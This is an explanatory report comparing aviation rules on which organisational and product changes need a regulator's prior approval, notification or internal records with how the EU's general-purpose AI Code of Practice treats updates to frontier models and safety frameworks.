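# Which changes need a regulator's approval first: aviation's rules and updates to frontier AI models and safety frameworks

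## How regulators deal with change: approval, notification and records

Civil aviation authorities examine airlines, airports and aircraft designs before they enter service, and certify the ones that pass. Airlines and airports later appoint new safety managers, buy different equipment and rewrite procedures. They need the regulator's formal approval before making some changes, only have to notify the regulator of others, and handle many others themselves. The European Union has much newer rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must also reassess risk and update their documents when a model or safety policy changes, but they don't need anyone's approval first.

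### A judgement made on one day

An examination shows a regulator what an organisation or product was like on one day. Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, lists Liège airport's certificate as dating from 15 September 2017 with no end date, and it stays valid unless the authority revokes it. The authority's 2017 findings are useful today only if it also knows what the airport has changed since.

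The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets worldwide standards on safety management in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the current text. Under Annex 19, a state checks that an organisation meets the requirements before it starts operating, then inspects and audits it to see whether it still does. Inspections cover only a sample of an organisation's work, and a lot can change between them, so Annex 19 also puts a duty on the organisation.

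That duty is part of the safety management system (SMS), an organisation's documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. Airlines flying internationally need one, as do aircraft designers and manufacturers, many maintenance companies, air traffic services and certified airports, and the responsible state must find each one acceptable. Management of change is one of the twelve required elements of an SMS. The organisation must have a process "to identify changes which may affect the level of safety risk" of its products or services, and must then manage the resulting risks. The standard has no threshold, list of kinds of change or approval step. Other rules determine whether the organisation must ask the regulator first.

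Amendment 2, applicable since 26 November 2026, kept that wording but added a recommendation that states manage their own changes too, because a state can also create risk when it reorganises its inspectorate or rewrites its regulations. According to an earlier ICAO paper, Annex 19 did not oblige states to have any formal process for managing such changes. It still does not, since the new text is a recommendation and not a standard.

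### What a regulator can ask for

In EU law, the public body that certifies and oversees an aviation organisation is called the competent authority. It is usually the national civil aviation authority, and it has roughly four ways of dealing with a change.

A regulator can require prior approval, so that a change may not take effect until the regulator has formally agreed to it. It can require notification beforehand, which gives officials a chance to examine the plan but does not make the organisation wait for consent. It can accept notification afterwards, which leaves officials to react to a change already in place. Or it can leave the change to the organisation and rely on a record that an inspector may read later. Each successive option saves the regulator work and the organisation time, but relies more on the organisation having judged its own change correctly.

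Belgium's rules for airports, or aerodromes in the legal vocabulary, show the first three as working categories. The Belgian Civil Aviation Authority's *GDF14 Guidance 2* fits the scheme on one page:

| Category | What falls under it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A fixed list taken from EU regulation | Application two months before the decision |
| Notification before the change | Changes selected by their risk and their impact on the aerodrome | Three-week review period |
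| Notification after the change | All other changes | Reported once a year |

In the Belgian scheme, a "change" is a planned action in the organisation, infrastructure or equipment, or a new regulation, that affects the obligations of the certificate. It counts only if no existing procedure in the aerodrome's manual covers it. An operator with a thorough manual therefore has fewer changes to report than one with a thin manual, even if both do the same work.

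The first row draws on the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 139/2014* (2014), which requires prior approval for any change affecting the terms of the certificate, the certification basis (the requirements against which the authority certified the aerodrome) or safety-critical equipment. It also requires prior approval for any change "significantly affecting" elements of the operator's management system. A parallel provision, ORO.GEN.130, covers airlines. An airline's main document is its air operator certificate, the authority's permission to fly passengers or cargo commercially within a stated scope. The Belgian Civil Aviation Authority uses the same form for a first application and for a later variation.

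Luxembourg applies the same regulation to its airport, with somewhat different guidance. Guichet.lu's *Application for changes to certified aerodromes (EASA Certificate)*, a government information page, lists the procedures and facilities that operators need approval to change, including low-visibility procedures, the level of fire-fighting cover and the procedure for handling changes that do not need approval. Operators in doubt are to contact the authority, DAC. DAC's *Changes for Certified Aerodromes* exempts maintenance and the replacement of equipment with equivalent equipment. Unlike Belgium, it defines a change as the creation or modification of a "functional system". The two countries can therefore start from different questions when sorting changes, although both must arrive at the same list of changes that need approval.

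### Where the Belgian lines fall in practice

The most detailed examples come from information security, an area close to software. The Belgian Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance material to Part-IS oversight* (2025) applies the scheme to digital weaknesses that could endanger aviation safety. An operator needs prior approval to add a new safety-critical asset to the scope of its security management system, or to contract out activities it uses to meet the security rules. It must give notice before appointing a new information security manager. Swapping one file-encryption tool for another, or updating training material as part of routine improvement, does not affect the management system.

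Some examples are less clear. The guidance lists the configuration of a new firewall among the changes with no impact on the management system, but a few paragraphs later it requires advance notice of any change in cybersecurity controls that might affect the operator's compliance. Because a firewall is a cybersecurity control, whoever classifies the change has to check what the old firewall did for compliance and whether the new one does the same.

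The fourth response, the record, applies here too. Even when a change needs neither approval from the authority nor notice to it, the operator must review and approve the change internally before making it, and must document it. These rules belong to what may be called an approved change procedure. The authority approves the procedure once, and the procedure defines which changes the operator can make without asking and how the operator will assess, manage and report them. The authority then relies on the procedure instead of judging each change itself. Altering the procedure needs prior approval, because otherwise an operator could widen its own freedom without outside review.

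Prior approval also creates work for the authority, which has to review each submission. Belgian aerodromes had to submit their first information security manuals for approval before the new rules applied in October 2025. The Belgian Civil Aviation Authority expected some manuals to arrive before the deadline but too late for it to finish reviewing them. It decided that those operators could continue operating during the review unless it had already found something that justified limits. This transitional arrangement for a new requirement made approval temporarily work more like notification, because the alternative was to stop airports from operating while their manuals awaited review.

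### The AI side

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, broadly the companies that develop AI models and place them on the market. A general-purpose AI model can serve many different tasks. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission's working definition covers models that can generate language, images or video and were trained with more than 10²³ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The threshold for these is 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times higher, according to PPC Land. A provider must notify the Commission when it is developing such a model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these providers.

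The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) explains how a provider can meet its duties. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the part that matters for changes and sets out commitments for models with systemic risk. A developer that undertakes to follow the Code is a signatory. The Code relies mainly on two documents.

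The Framework covers the whole company and describes how the signatory assesses and limits severe risks across its models. It lists the levels of risk the signatory distinguishes, the protections it would need at each level, who inside the company is responsible, and how the signatory will revise the document. It also sets triggers, which are conditions that oblige the developer to run further tests, such as reaching a set amount of training computation or opening a model to more users. In the Model Report, which covers a single model, the signatory justifies to the AI Office why that model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it has to submit the report before release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

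The signatory does not wait for an answer in either case. It confirms its own Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and gives the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. It provides later versions on the same terms. In the Belgian vocabulary, a revision of the Framework requires notification after the change. The Code's separate duties on when to revise each document do not require approval either.

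### Changing an organisation and changing a product

Aviation regulates an organisation and its product separately, even when one company is responsible for both. An aircraft design has its own type certificate, and changes to the design are either major or minor. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. The company that holds the type certificate must also run a safety management system (SMS). It can redesign a flight control without reorganising its safety department, and vice versa.

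An AI developer is in much the same position. Changing the Framework resembles changing an organisation's management system, where the question is whether the company will still notice and deal with dangers as it did before. Changing a model resembles changing an aircraft design, where the question is whether this particular product is still safe enough. A model update here means any change to a model in service or to its surroundings. That includes new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), new tools, altered safety filters, a bigger computing budget or a wider group of users. Samwald and colleagues take a similarly broad view of what to assess, including the software around a model and the computing resources available to it while it runs.

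The first step in classifying an AI change is to decide whether it is a change to the model, the Framework or both. If a company gives one executive the power to accept risks that a committee used to decide on, it has changed the Framework but not its models. Connecting a model to the internet may make its risks quite different without changing the Framework. A new training method that the company will use for all its models is probably a change to both.

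The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, a Framework contains the company's criteria for acceptable risk as well as its procedures and organisation chart. A signatory that relaxes those criteria is rewriting something close to its own certification basis, whereas an aerodrome operator does not write its certification basis and needs prior approval for a change that affects it. Second, an aviation authority compares a change with something it has already approved. The AI Office has received the Framework and the Model Report but has certified neither, so it has no approved version to compare a change with.

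The European Commission has explained that a company which modifies someone else's AI model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. That test determines who counts as a provider, not whether the original developer's own update calls for a new risk assessment.

### Legal force

ICAO's standards bind states, but ICAO describes their force as depending on whether a state has notified a difference between its own rules and the standard. National or EU law then binds companies. For aerodrome operators, that law includes the 2014 regulation. An operator that makes a change on the approval list without approval breaks the regulation, even if the change turns out well. Guidance such as Belgium's explains the regulation but cannot replace it.

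The Code is a voluntary way for a provider to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission states that the Code itself "does not impose obligations", and a provider may use other adequate means to show compliance. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land reported, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The Commission formally approved the Code on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Skadden (2025), which expected the Code to shape what regulators look for.

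Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could update every document on time and still fall short of the Act's requirements, and a company could meet them without signing the Code. A missed update is still serious for a signatory, because the European Commission has said that when it enforces the Act against signatories, it will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

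The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out enforcement powers that include fines and have applied since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists requests for information, access to models and recalls. A recall can undo a change that proves dangerous, but only after the model is released. With prior approval, the operator has to make its case first, and the authority can refuse before anyone is exposed to the risk.

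## Deciding whether an aviation organisation's change needs prior approval

An airline deciding whether a change needs prior approval starts with ORO.GEN.130, a provision of the EU's 2012 regulation on air operations. The United Kingdom kept the provision when it left the EU. *The Aviation Safety (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) replaced "competent authority" with "CAA" (the UK's Civil Aviation Authority), so British and EU airlines apply the same test.

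### The rule for airlines

The British text, in the CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, requires an airline to get prior approval for any change affecting the scope of its air operator certificate (AOC) or its operations specifications. The specifications are the schedule attached to the certificate, which lists in detail what the airline may do, such as which aircraft types it may fly and which special operations it may carry out. This half of the test is fairly easy to apply. If the authority would have to reissue either document to keep it accurate, the airline has to wait for the new version.

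The other half concerns the management system. A separate provision, ORO.GEN.200, lists the elements that every airline's system must have, and a change affecting either of the first two needs prior approval:

- the lines of responsibility and accountability throughout the company, including the accountable manager's direct accountability for safety;
- the safety policy, which describes the company's overall philosophy and principles on safety.

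The accountable manager is the person with the authority to ensure that the company can finance its operations and carry them out according to the rules.

The aerodrome regulation requires approval only for changes "significantly affecting" the management system. The airline rule covers fewer elements but has no such threshold. An airline therefore needs approval to amend one paragraph of its safety policy, but may not need it to overhaul hazard reporting completely. The word "affecting" in the airline rule presumably allows spelling corrections without approval, although the rule has no test for that.

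The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on the rule, *AMC/GM to Annex III (Part-ORO)*, lists typical changes that may affect the certificate or the management system. They include changes to the airline's name, legal entity, principal place of business, scope of activities, locations, facilities and accountable manager. Another entry, for the operator's required documentation, "safety policy and procedures", would cover almost every revision of a manual if read alone. Because the list gives changes that *may* affect the certificate or management system, an airline that finds its change there still has to check the rule to decide whether it does.

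### Why accountability and the safety policy

The remaining elements of the management system include hazard identification and risk management, staff training, documentation and compliance monitoring. An airline can revise these under its approved change procedure unless another rule requires prior approval for a particular item.

The rule gives no reason for this division, but the general approach to oversight suggests one. EASA's *AIR OPS rules, AMC/GM and CS-FTL.1* (2014) start from the principle that responsibility for safe operations "lies with the organisation", and describe the rules as a move towards giving organisations more of the work. An authority that lets an airline judge most of its own changes has to know who judges them and on what principles. The airline's lines of accountability and safety policy set these out. If either changes, the airline may assess all its later changes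 differently.

EASA's *Annex to Decision 2017/007/R* (2017) also distinguishes accountability, an obligation that nobody can delegate, from responsibility, which a manager can delegate. Moving accountability for safety from one post to another is therefore more than a reassignment of work. If the AI developer in the earlier example had been an airline, it would probably have needed approval before it gave one executive a committee's power to accept risks.

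A weakness of this division is that an airline could adopt a more lenient method of scoring risks without changing its safety policy. As ORO.GEN.130(a) is worded, that change would not need approval because it belongs to risk management, even though it could alter more decisions than a new policy statement would. The authority would have to catch it through notification or an audit.

### A new manager or a new reporting line

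Airlines and regulators have disagreed about what counts as a change to the lines of responsibility. An airline's nominated persons are the managers it names to the authority as responsible for areas such as flight operations and crew training. Replacing the head of flight operations changes a name on the organisation chart but not the chart's structure.

Before 2017, EASA's list of typical changes included the nominated persons as well as the accountable manager. In a consultation that opened in 2015, EASA proposed to clarify that replacing a nominated person does not need prior approval, and many commenters objected. The wider package of guidance drew 275 comments from 36 commentators, including national authorities and airlines. EASA kept its position in its *Update of the acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2017), arguing that the rules adopted in 2012 did not provide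 for such an approval. It added that an authority and an airline can write specific conditions for these appointments into the airline's change procedure. EASA accepted that its instructions to authorities could be read as requiring approval, and amended them.

The revised list replaces the nominated persons with the "reporting lines between the accountable manager and the nominated person". Replacing the head of flight operations therefore requires notice, while having that post report to the commercial director requires approval. The accountable manager is still listed as an individual, so appointing a new one requires approval.

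EASA's main argument was about what the 2012 rules allow, so it did not settle whether approval of each new manager would be safer. The rules differ for continuing airworthiness management organisations (CAMOs), which plan and oversee the maintenance that keeps aircraft fit to fly. The CAA's *CAMO.A.130 Changes to the organisation* requires a CAMO to get prior approval for changes to its nominated personnel and to their reporting lines. This rule refers to the EU's 2018 aviation safety regulation, while the airline rule still cites the 2008 one, so the CAMO rule was written after the dispute over airline managers.

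| Change | Airline | CAMO |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the certificate | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| Reporting lines to the accountable manager | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| New person in a nominated post | Notification beforehand | Prior approval |
| Safety policy | Prior approval | Not on the list |
| Procedure for changes that need no approval | Prior approval | Prior approval |

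Many airlines are also CAMOs, so the same appointment can need only notice under one approval but consent under the other. Whoever classifies the appointment has to check both lists.

### Items that other rules reserve for approval

ORO.GEN.130(a) does not contain every change that needs approval. Paragraph (b) sets the procedure for any change that needs prior approval under the wider body of air operations rules, and those requirements are scattered over many provisions. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.GEN.130(b) Changes related to an AOC holder* collects them in a checklist. The main items concern:

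- **Crew:** training and checking programmes, and procedures for pilots who fly more than one aircraft type or cabin crew who work on four.
- **Defective equipment:** the minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and procedures for extending the time allowed for repairs.
- **Flight planning:** fuel schemes and the method for establishing minimum flight altitudes.
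- **Flying technique and performance:** steep approaches, short landings, reduced landing distances and approaches that the crew will not fly as stabilised ones.
- **Business arrangements:** leasing agreements.
- **Special operations:** the specific approvals that an airline needs for certain demanding kinds of flight, and dangerous goods training.
- **Dealings with the regulator:** alternative means of complying with a rule, and the procedure for items that the airline will only notify.

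Many of these entries allow an airline to operate with less margin than usual, such as with reduced landing distances. Others are methods for calculating a limit. For example, the authority approves an airline's method for calculating minimum altitudes, and the airline can then calculate the altitude for a new route itself. The authority doesn't have to examine each result, but a change to the method has greater consequences than a change to any one figure.

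The checklist follows the underlying rules, so it changes when they do. On 30 October 2025 the British version gained the method for establishing aerodrome operating minima (the visibility and cloud limits for using an airport), special refuelling of aeroplanes, and helicopter refuelling with the rotors turning. The 2014 EU version included evacuation procedures with a reduced cabin crew, which are no longer on the British list. An old copy can therefore omit changes that need approval or include changes that no longer do. Even the current list is explicitly not exhaustive, and a change missing from it may still need approval under another rule. For EU airlines, EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026) gather the regulation and guidance in one document, most recently revised in March 2026. EASA's *Part-ORO* page lists amendments to the guidance, including one from July 2026 on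 flight simulators.

### From application to formal approval

Under EASA's 2017 guidance, an airline that has classified a change as needing approval should first assess the change's safety risks, but it only has to give the authority this assessment if asked. The airline then applies for approval and provides "any relevant documentation".

Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, an application to amend an airline's certificate should arrive at least 30 days before the intended change. For a planned change of nominated person or safety manager, the airline should inform the CAA at least 20 days ahead. EASA had raised the notice period for nominated persons from 10 days to 20 in 2017. If a change is unplanned, for instance because a manager dies or resigns without notice, the airline should report it at the earliest opportunity.

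These periods come from "acceptable means of compliance", which EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2017/007/R* (2017) describes as non-binding standards. An airline that follows them has met the rule, but it may be able to meet it in another way. The binding text only requires the airline to apply before the change takes place. An airline that applies ten days ahead has not necessarily broken the law, but it should expect to postpone the change.

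The CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes* requires the authority to verify that the organisation complies with the applicable requirements before it issues the approval. The CAA must also prescribe the conditions under which the organisation may operate during the change, unless it decides that it needs to suspend the certificate. For example, an airline moving its operations centre could have to keep the old one staffed until the new one has passed an inspection. Once the CAA is satisfied that the organisation complies, it "shall approve the change", which gives it little discretion to refuse a compliant change merely because officials would have preferred another plan.

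Neither provision sets a date by which the authority must answer. The 30 days are a filing period, and even after they run out, the airline may implement the change only when it receives formal approval. After giving the 20-day notice for a new manager, the airline can make the appointment on the planned date without a reply, unless its own change procedure provides otherwise. Officials can use the interval to raise a problem.

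Under EASA's guidance, an operator that changes its company name should urgently submit a new application. If nothing else has changed, it can attach a copy of the documents it filed under the old name.

### Going ahead without approval

If an organisation makes a change that needs prior approval without having received it, the CAA "shall suspend, limit or revoke" the organisation's certificate under ARO.GEN.330(b). The CAA must take one of these measures but can choose which, and a limitation could be narrow, such as a ban on using the new aircraft. It can also take other enforcement measures.

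The provision has no exception for a change that turned out to be safe, or for an airline that made an honest mistake about the category. By contrast, for an ordinary, less serious breach (a "level 2" finding), the authority gives the organisation an initial period of up to three months to correct the problem. An airline therefore risks much more by wrongly treating a change as one it can make without approval than by submitting an application it did not need, so it makes sense to ask the authority when in doubt.

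Sorting changes correctly also helps an organisation qualify for a longer oversight cycle. The authority can extend the cycle to as long as 36 months if the organisation meets several conditions, including having continuously shown that it has "full control over all changes".

### What the Federal Aviation Administration approves

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve amendments to an airline's certificate and operations specifications, but its rules on safety management leave changes to the management system largely to the airline.

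Under section 119.51 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline that wants to change its operations specifications must apply to the FAA, and the amendment takes effect on the date the FAA approves it. The text printed by the US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2011) requires at least 90 days' lead time for mergers, acquisitions of airline assets that require an additional showing of safety, changes in the kind of operation, restarts after a bankruptcy suspension, and the first introduction of aircraft not yet proven in this kind of service. In all other cases, the period is 15 days. The FAA can approve a shorter time.

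An application to amend the certificate itself also has to arrive 15 days ahead, according to the FAA's *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024). The FAA grants it if safety in air commerce and the public interest allow it. This test is broader than the European one, which is whether the organisation meets the applicable requirements. The FAA can also amend operations specifications on its own initiative. It normally has to give the airline at least 30 days' notice, and the airline can petition for reconsideration, but the FAA can act sooner in an emergency.

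Some changes, such as moving an airline's principal base of operations, require both notice and approval. An airline must notify the FAA in writing at least 30 days before it moves its principal base of operations, main operations base or main maintenance base, according to GPO's *§ 119.49 Contents of operations specifications* (2013). The operations specifications must also state the location of the principal base, so an airline that moves it needs an amendment as well.

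*Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (eCFR, 2015), in the same title of the online federal code, requires an airline to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operational procedure. The airline must analyse the system's purpose, operating environment, staff, equipment and interfaces, and identify the hazards. It then develops controls and evaluates whether the risk will be acceptable with them before putting them in place. The airline makes each of these decisions itself, but if the FAA asks, it must provide information demonstrating that its safety management system meets the requirements.

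The same applies to the safety policy. The accountable executive, who has final authority over the airline's operations and controls its money and staff, must sign the policy and review it regularly. Under Part 5, the policy must include safety objectives, a reporting policy and a code of ethics, among other things, and the airline must identify which levels of management can accept a safety risk. Part 5 does not require approval to move that power between levels. A European airline that did so would probably be changing its lines of accountability, and would therefore need prior approval.

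Part 5 uses the words "approve" and "accept", but not for routine revisions by airlines. Certain aircraft manufacturers had to submit a plan for introducing their safety management systems to the FAA for approval. Existing charter and commuter operators have to send a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027, in a form the FAA accepts. Airlines already had systems the FAA had found acceptable. When the agency tightened the requirements in 2024, it gave these airlines 12 months from 28 May to comply, according to the FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024).

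| Change at a US airline | What the FAA requires |
|---|---|
| Operations specifications | Approval; application 90 or 15 days ahead |
| Certificate | Approval; application 15 days ahead |
| Location of a main base | Written notice 30 days ahead, plus an amendment if the operations specifications change |
| Safety policy or safety management process | No approval under Part 5; evidence of compliance on request |

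Other FAA rules require approval for particular items, such as crew training programmes, so an American airline cannot tell from Part 5 alone whether it may make a change without approval.

### Four changes at one airline

Suppose a large European airline plans to add an aircraft type, rewrite its safety policy, replace its safety manager and buy new rostering software. It has to classify each change separately, even if it runs them as one project.

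| Change | EU and UK classification | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft type | Prior approval | Operations specifications, ORO.GEN.130(a)(1) |
| Rewritten safety policy | Prior approval | Management system, ORO.GEN.130(a)(2) |
| New safety manager | Notification, normally 20 days ahead in the UK | EASA's published answer and the UK time frames |
| New rostering software | Managed and notified under the approved change procedure | ORO.GEN.130(c) and ORO.GEN.205 |

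**The aircraft type** needs approval because the operations specifications list the types that the airline may fly. The airline will probably need several other approvals too. The new type requires its own minimum equipment list and crew training programmes, both of which are on the checklist. If pilots will fly the old and new types in the same period, the airline needs approval for that procedure as well. The airline must submit the certificate application at least 30 days ahead, but if it starts preparing for the other approvals only then, it is likely to miss its launch date. A US airline would also need amended operations specifications. It would have to file 90 days ahead if the aircraft had never been proven in airline service, but that reason would not apply to a type that other US airlines already fly.

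**Changes to the safety policy** need approval even if the new version is stricter, because ORO.GEN.130 covers any change that affects the policy. The airline can consult staff and prepare training on the draft, but it cannot bring the new policy into force until the regulator approves it. In the United States, the accountable executive's signature would be enough under Part 5.

An airline can replace its **safety manager** without prior approval, even though the job is important and the authority examined the original appointment when it certified the airline. EASA's *FAQ n.19140*, last updated in February 2014, explains that the binding rules do not require an airline to have a safety manager. Appointing one is a way of meeting a broader requirement.

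The answer changes if the accountable manager also serves as safety manager, because a new person in the combined role is a new accountable manager, and that change needs approval. This mostly happens at small operators, since EASA's guidance allows the combination for "non-complex" ones, which generally have no more than 20 full-time staff in the regulated activity. At a large airline, the appointment could need approval for two other reasons. The new safety manager might report to the head of operations when the previous one reported to the accountable manager, which changes the lines of responsibility. Or the same person might be in charge of safety management at the airline's CAMO, where nominated personnel need approval. An American airline would have to notify the FAA within ten days of a change in its director of safety.

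**The rostering software** does not appear on the checklist, and buying it changes neither the certificate nor the two protected elements of the management system. But ORO.GEN.205, reproduced on the same page as EASA's *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system*, still requires the airline to ensure that a purchased product complies with the applicable requirements and that its management system considers any safety hazards the product brings. Software that miscounts rest periods could put tired pilots on hundreds of flights before anyone noticed. A reworded safety policy is unlikely to do that much harm so quickly, yet it needs prior approval and the software does not. ORO.GEN.130 sorts changes by what they alter, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

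Before deciding that it only needs to notify the authority, the airline should check what else the software will change. The authority has to approve the airline's flight time specification scheme, which sets limits on duty and rest. That approval stands if the software only applies the existing scheme, but the airline has to apply for approval first if it wants to alter the scheme to get more efficient rosters. EU airlines also have to run an information security management system, and under the Belgian guidance, adding a safety-critical asset to that system's scope needs prior approval. The airline therefore has to decide whether its rostering system is safety-critical before it can finish classifying the purchase.

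## Changes made without prior approval, and how authorities pick some for review

An airline can buy new rostering software without its regulator's prior approval, but under the CAA's version of ORO.GEN.130(c) it must follow its approved change procedure.

### What the authority sees

A companion rule, ARO.GEN.310(c), covers the authority's approval of the procedure. According to EASA, the authority and the organisation may agree at initial certification on a more specific scope of changes that won't need approval, within the limits of the other rules. Two airlines with similar fleets may therefore be free to make different changes without approval, so anyone checking how a change is classified needs to read the airline's procedure as well as the regulation.

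The CAA still hears about these changes, and ARO.GEN.330(c) requires it to assess each notification and verify that the airline complies with the rules. If the airline doesn't comply, the CAA must tell it and request further changes, and must follow its enforcement procedure if the problem amounts to a formal finding. The rule doesn't give the CAA a deadline or make the airline wait for the result, so the CAA might find a fault in the rostering software only after pilots have flown the first rosters.

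An authority can reduce that risk by asking for early notice. Under the Hellenic CAA's *Changes Application Form*, reissued in February 2026, Greek airlines submit notified changes at least 30 days before they take effect. An inspector checks the change and signs the form alone, whereas an approval also needs the signatures of two senior officials. If the inspector finds a breach, the airline has to start again with a new form. An airline can still amend its operations manual immediately in the interest of safety, as long as it has already applied for any approval the change needs.

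### The steps inside the organisation

ORO.GEN.130(c) leaves the details of the method to the procedure. In most safety management systems the sequence is roughly the following, shown here for the rostering software:

1. Describe the change. The airline writes down what the software will do, which crews and bases it covers, which other systems feed it data, and how the switch from the old system will work.
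2. Find the hazards. People who build rosters and people who fly them look for ways the change could cause harm. The software might miscount rest across time zones, or the old and new systems might give a pilot different duties during the switch.
3. Estimate the risk. For each hazard, the airline judges how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
4. Set controls. The airline could run both systems side by side for two months, check every roster against the legal limits with a separate tool, and keep the old system ready in case the new one fails.
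5. Decide. A manager with the authority to accept the remaining risk agrees to the change, postpones it or rejects it.
6. Monitor. After the launch, the airline tracks fatigue reports and breaches of the rest limits, and compares them with what it assumed in step 3.

A lot depends on how the airline first describes the change. If it calls the project "replacing the rostering tool", nobody may think to examine the phone app through which pilots learn about late roster changes. The switchover should also have its own hazard search, because a system that is safe before and after a change can still be dangerous while technicians are partway through it.

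### Air traffic services: notify first, then wait to see

Air traffic control providers follow another method, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017). One provision, ATM/ANS.OR.A.040, works much like the airline rule. A provider needs prior approval to change its services or management system unless the change falls under a procedure that the authority has approved. EASA's *Which changes require prior approval* (2022) advises authorities to decide what the procedure may cover according to the provider's "maturity and reliability". Changes to the scope of services should always need approval, but the authority can let a provider appoint managers or revise its quality system without prior approval.

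When a change needs approval, the authority should acknowledge the notification within 10 working days and assess the change within 30 working days of receiving all the evidence, under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATM/ANS.AR* (2017). The airline rules have no such timetable.

A separate provision, ATM/ANS.OR.A.045, covers changes to the "functional system". The UK CAA's *Change management and change notification process* defines this as "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment including hardware and software" that performs a function in air traffic management. Such changes include a new radar processor or a new way of dividing work between controllers. Romania's aviation authority, AACR, sorts functional-system changes by whether it needs to examine them, and all other changes by whether they need prior approval.

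*Notification* (2019), a set of workshop slides from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reproduces the provider's duties under A.045. The provider must notify the authority of a planned change and, if asked, supply enough information for the authority to decide whether to review "the argument for the change". This is the provider's reasoned case, with evidence, that the service will be acceptably safe. The provider must also inform other service providers affected by the change and, where feasible, affected aviation companies such as airlines.

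The authority then decides whether to review the argument. If it decides to do so, EASA's guidance says the change "must not enter into operational service before the approval is granted". A notified change can therefore come to need prior approval, which the authority decides case by case rather than from a fixed list. Approval can also be partial. Under Transport Malta's *Procedures for the Notification of Changes to the Functional System*, only the parts of a change whose argument the authority has approved may enter service. The UK's arrangement is formally stricter, since the UK CAA requires prior approval for functional-system changes in general and treats the review as optional.

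Authorities need time to decide whether to review a change, and some set the notice period by the type of change. The *Change Notification Form* (2024) from AACK, Kosovo's aviation authority, sets minimum notice periods of 10 working days for a routine change, 35 for a non-complex one and 90 for a complex one. Urgent changes follow their own approved procedure. AACK may review a change in any of these classes. The Irish Aviation Authority's notification page, *European Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/373*, also sets 10 working days for routine changes.

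### The selection criteria

Rule ATM/ANS.AR.C.035 governs the choice of changes to review. EASA's guidance on the rule bases the choice on a combination of two things:

- "the likelihood that the safety (support) argument may be complex or unfamiliar" to the provider;
- "the severity of the consequences associated with the change".

Likelihood here means the chance that the provider gets its reasoning wrong, not the chance of an accident. The authority estimates it from how new the change is and how good the provider's safety management has been. Because the authority has only rough information at this early stage, it should judge severity conservatively under the guidance.

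The guidance suggests plotting the two estimates, likelihood and severity, on a grid and drawing a line beyond which the authority reviews the change. The line is straight if the scales are logarithmic. The guidance leaves the scores and the threshold to each authority, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose each estimate gets a score from 1 to 5, and each step up represents a tenfold increase. Adding the two scores then has the same effect as multiplying likelihood by severity, and an authority might review every change with a total of 7 or more.

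| Change | Unfamiliar argument | Severity | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled update of the map on controllers' screens | 1 | 4 | 5 | No review |
| Moving a control tower's staff to a remote room with camera images | 5 | 5 | 10 | Review |

An error in the map update could do serious harm, but the provider has made many such updates by the same method. The guidance allows authorities to exempt routine changes of this kind if the provider has consistently assessed them, carried them out and shown them to be safe. For the remote tower, the provider has to argue for the first time that cameras can replace a view through a window.

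If the same provider later moves a fifth tower with the same equipment, the argument is familiar and might score only 1. The total of 6 is below the threshold, even though a mistake would be just as serious. For such cases the guidance offers an extra criterion, under which the authority always reviews changes with very high potential severity. The stated reason is that "judgements of low probabilities based on limited information are often unreliable", and that the resulting error grows with the size of the possible loss. Underestimating a probability by one in a thousand matters 200 times more when 200 lives are at stake than when one is. The authority can skip changes with minor potential severity, though it may keep the option to review them in case the estimate of severity was wrong.

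The guidance also suggests reviewing some changes at random. The authority can then check whether the provider's argument was sound and whether it would have picked that change under its normal criteria. Without random checks, it would learn little about mistakes in the changes it chose not to review.

When EASA consulted on the draft rules in 2014, the most contentious issues included the authority's use of risk to decide which changes to review and the definition of a functional system.

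### How self-management fails

An organisation can divide one large change into several small ones. It could introduce the rostering software as a new database in March, a new interface in May and a new scheduling algorithm in July. If each assessment compares the system only with its previous version, every step looks minor and nobody assesses the whole. When a change that needs approval brings about others that don't, the Hellenic CAA requires the airline to put them all on one form, so the inspector sees them together. This doesn't help if no change in the series needs approval by itself, but an auditor can look for the pattern by comparing today's system with the one the authority last examined.

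Organisations also misclassify changes, sometimes by honest mistake. But notice periods give them a reason to classify complex changes as routine. Under AACK's form, doing so shortens the notice period by 80 working days, or sixteen weeks. AACK can guard against this by reviewing any change, but the official reading the form relies mostly on the provider's own description.

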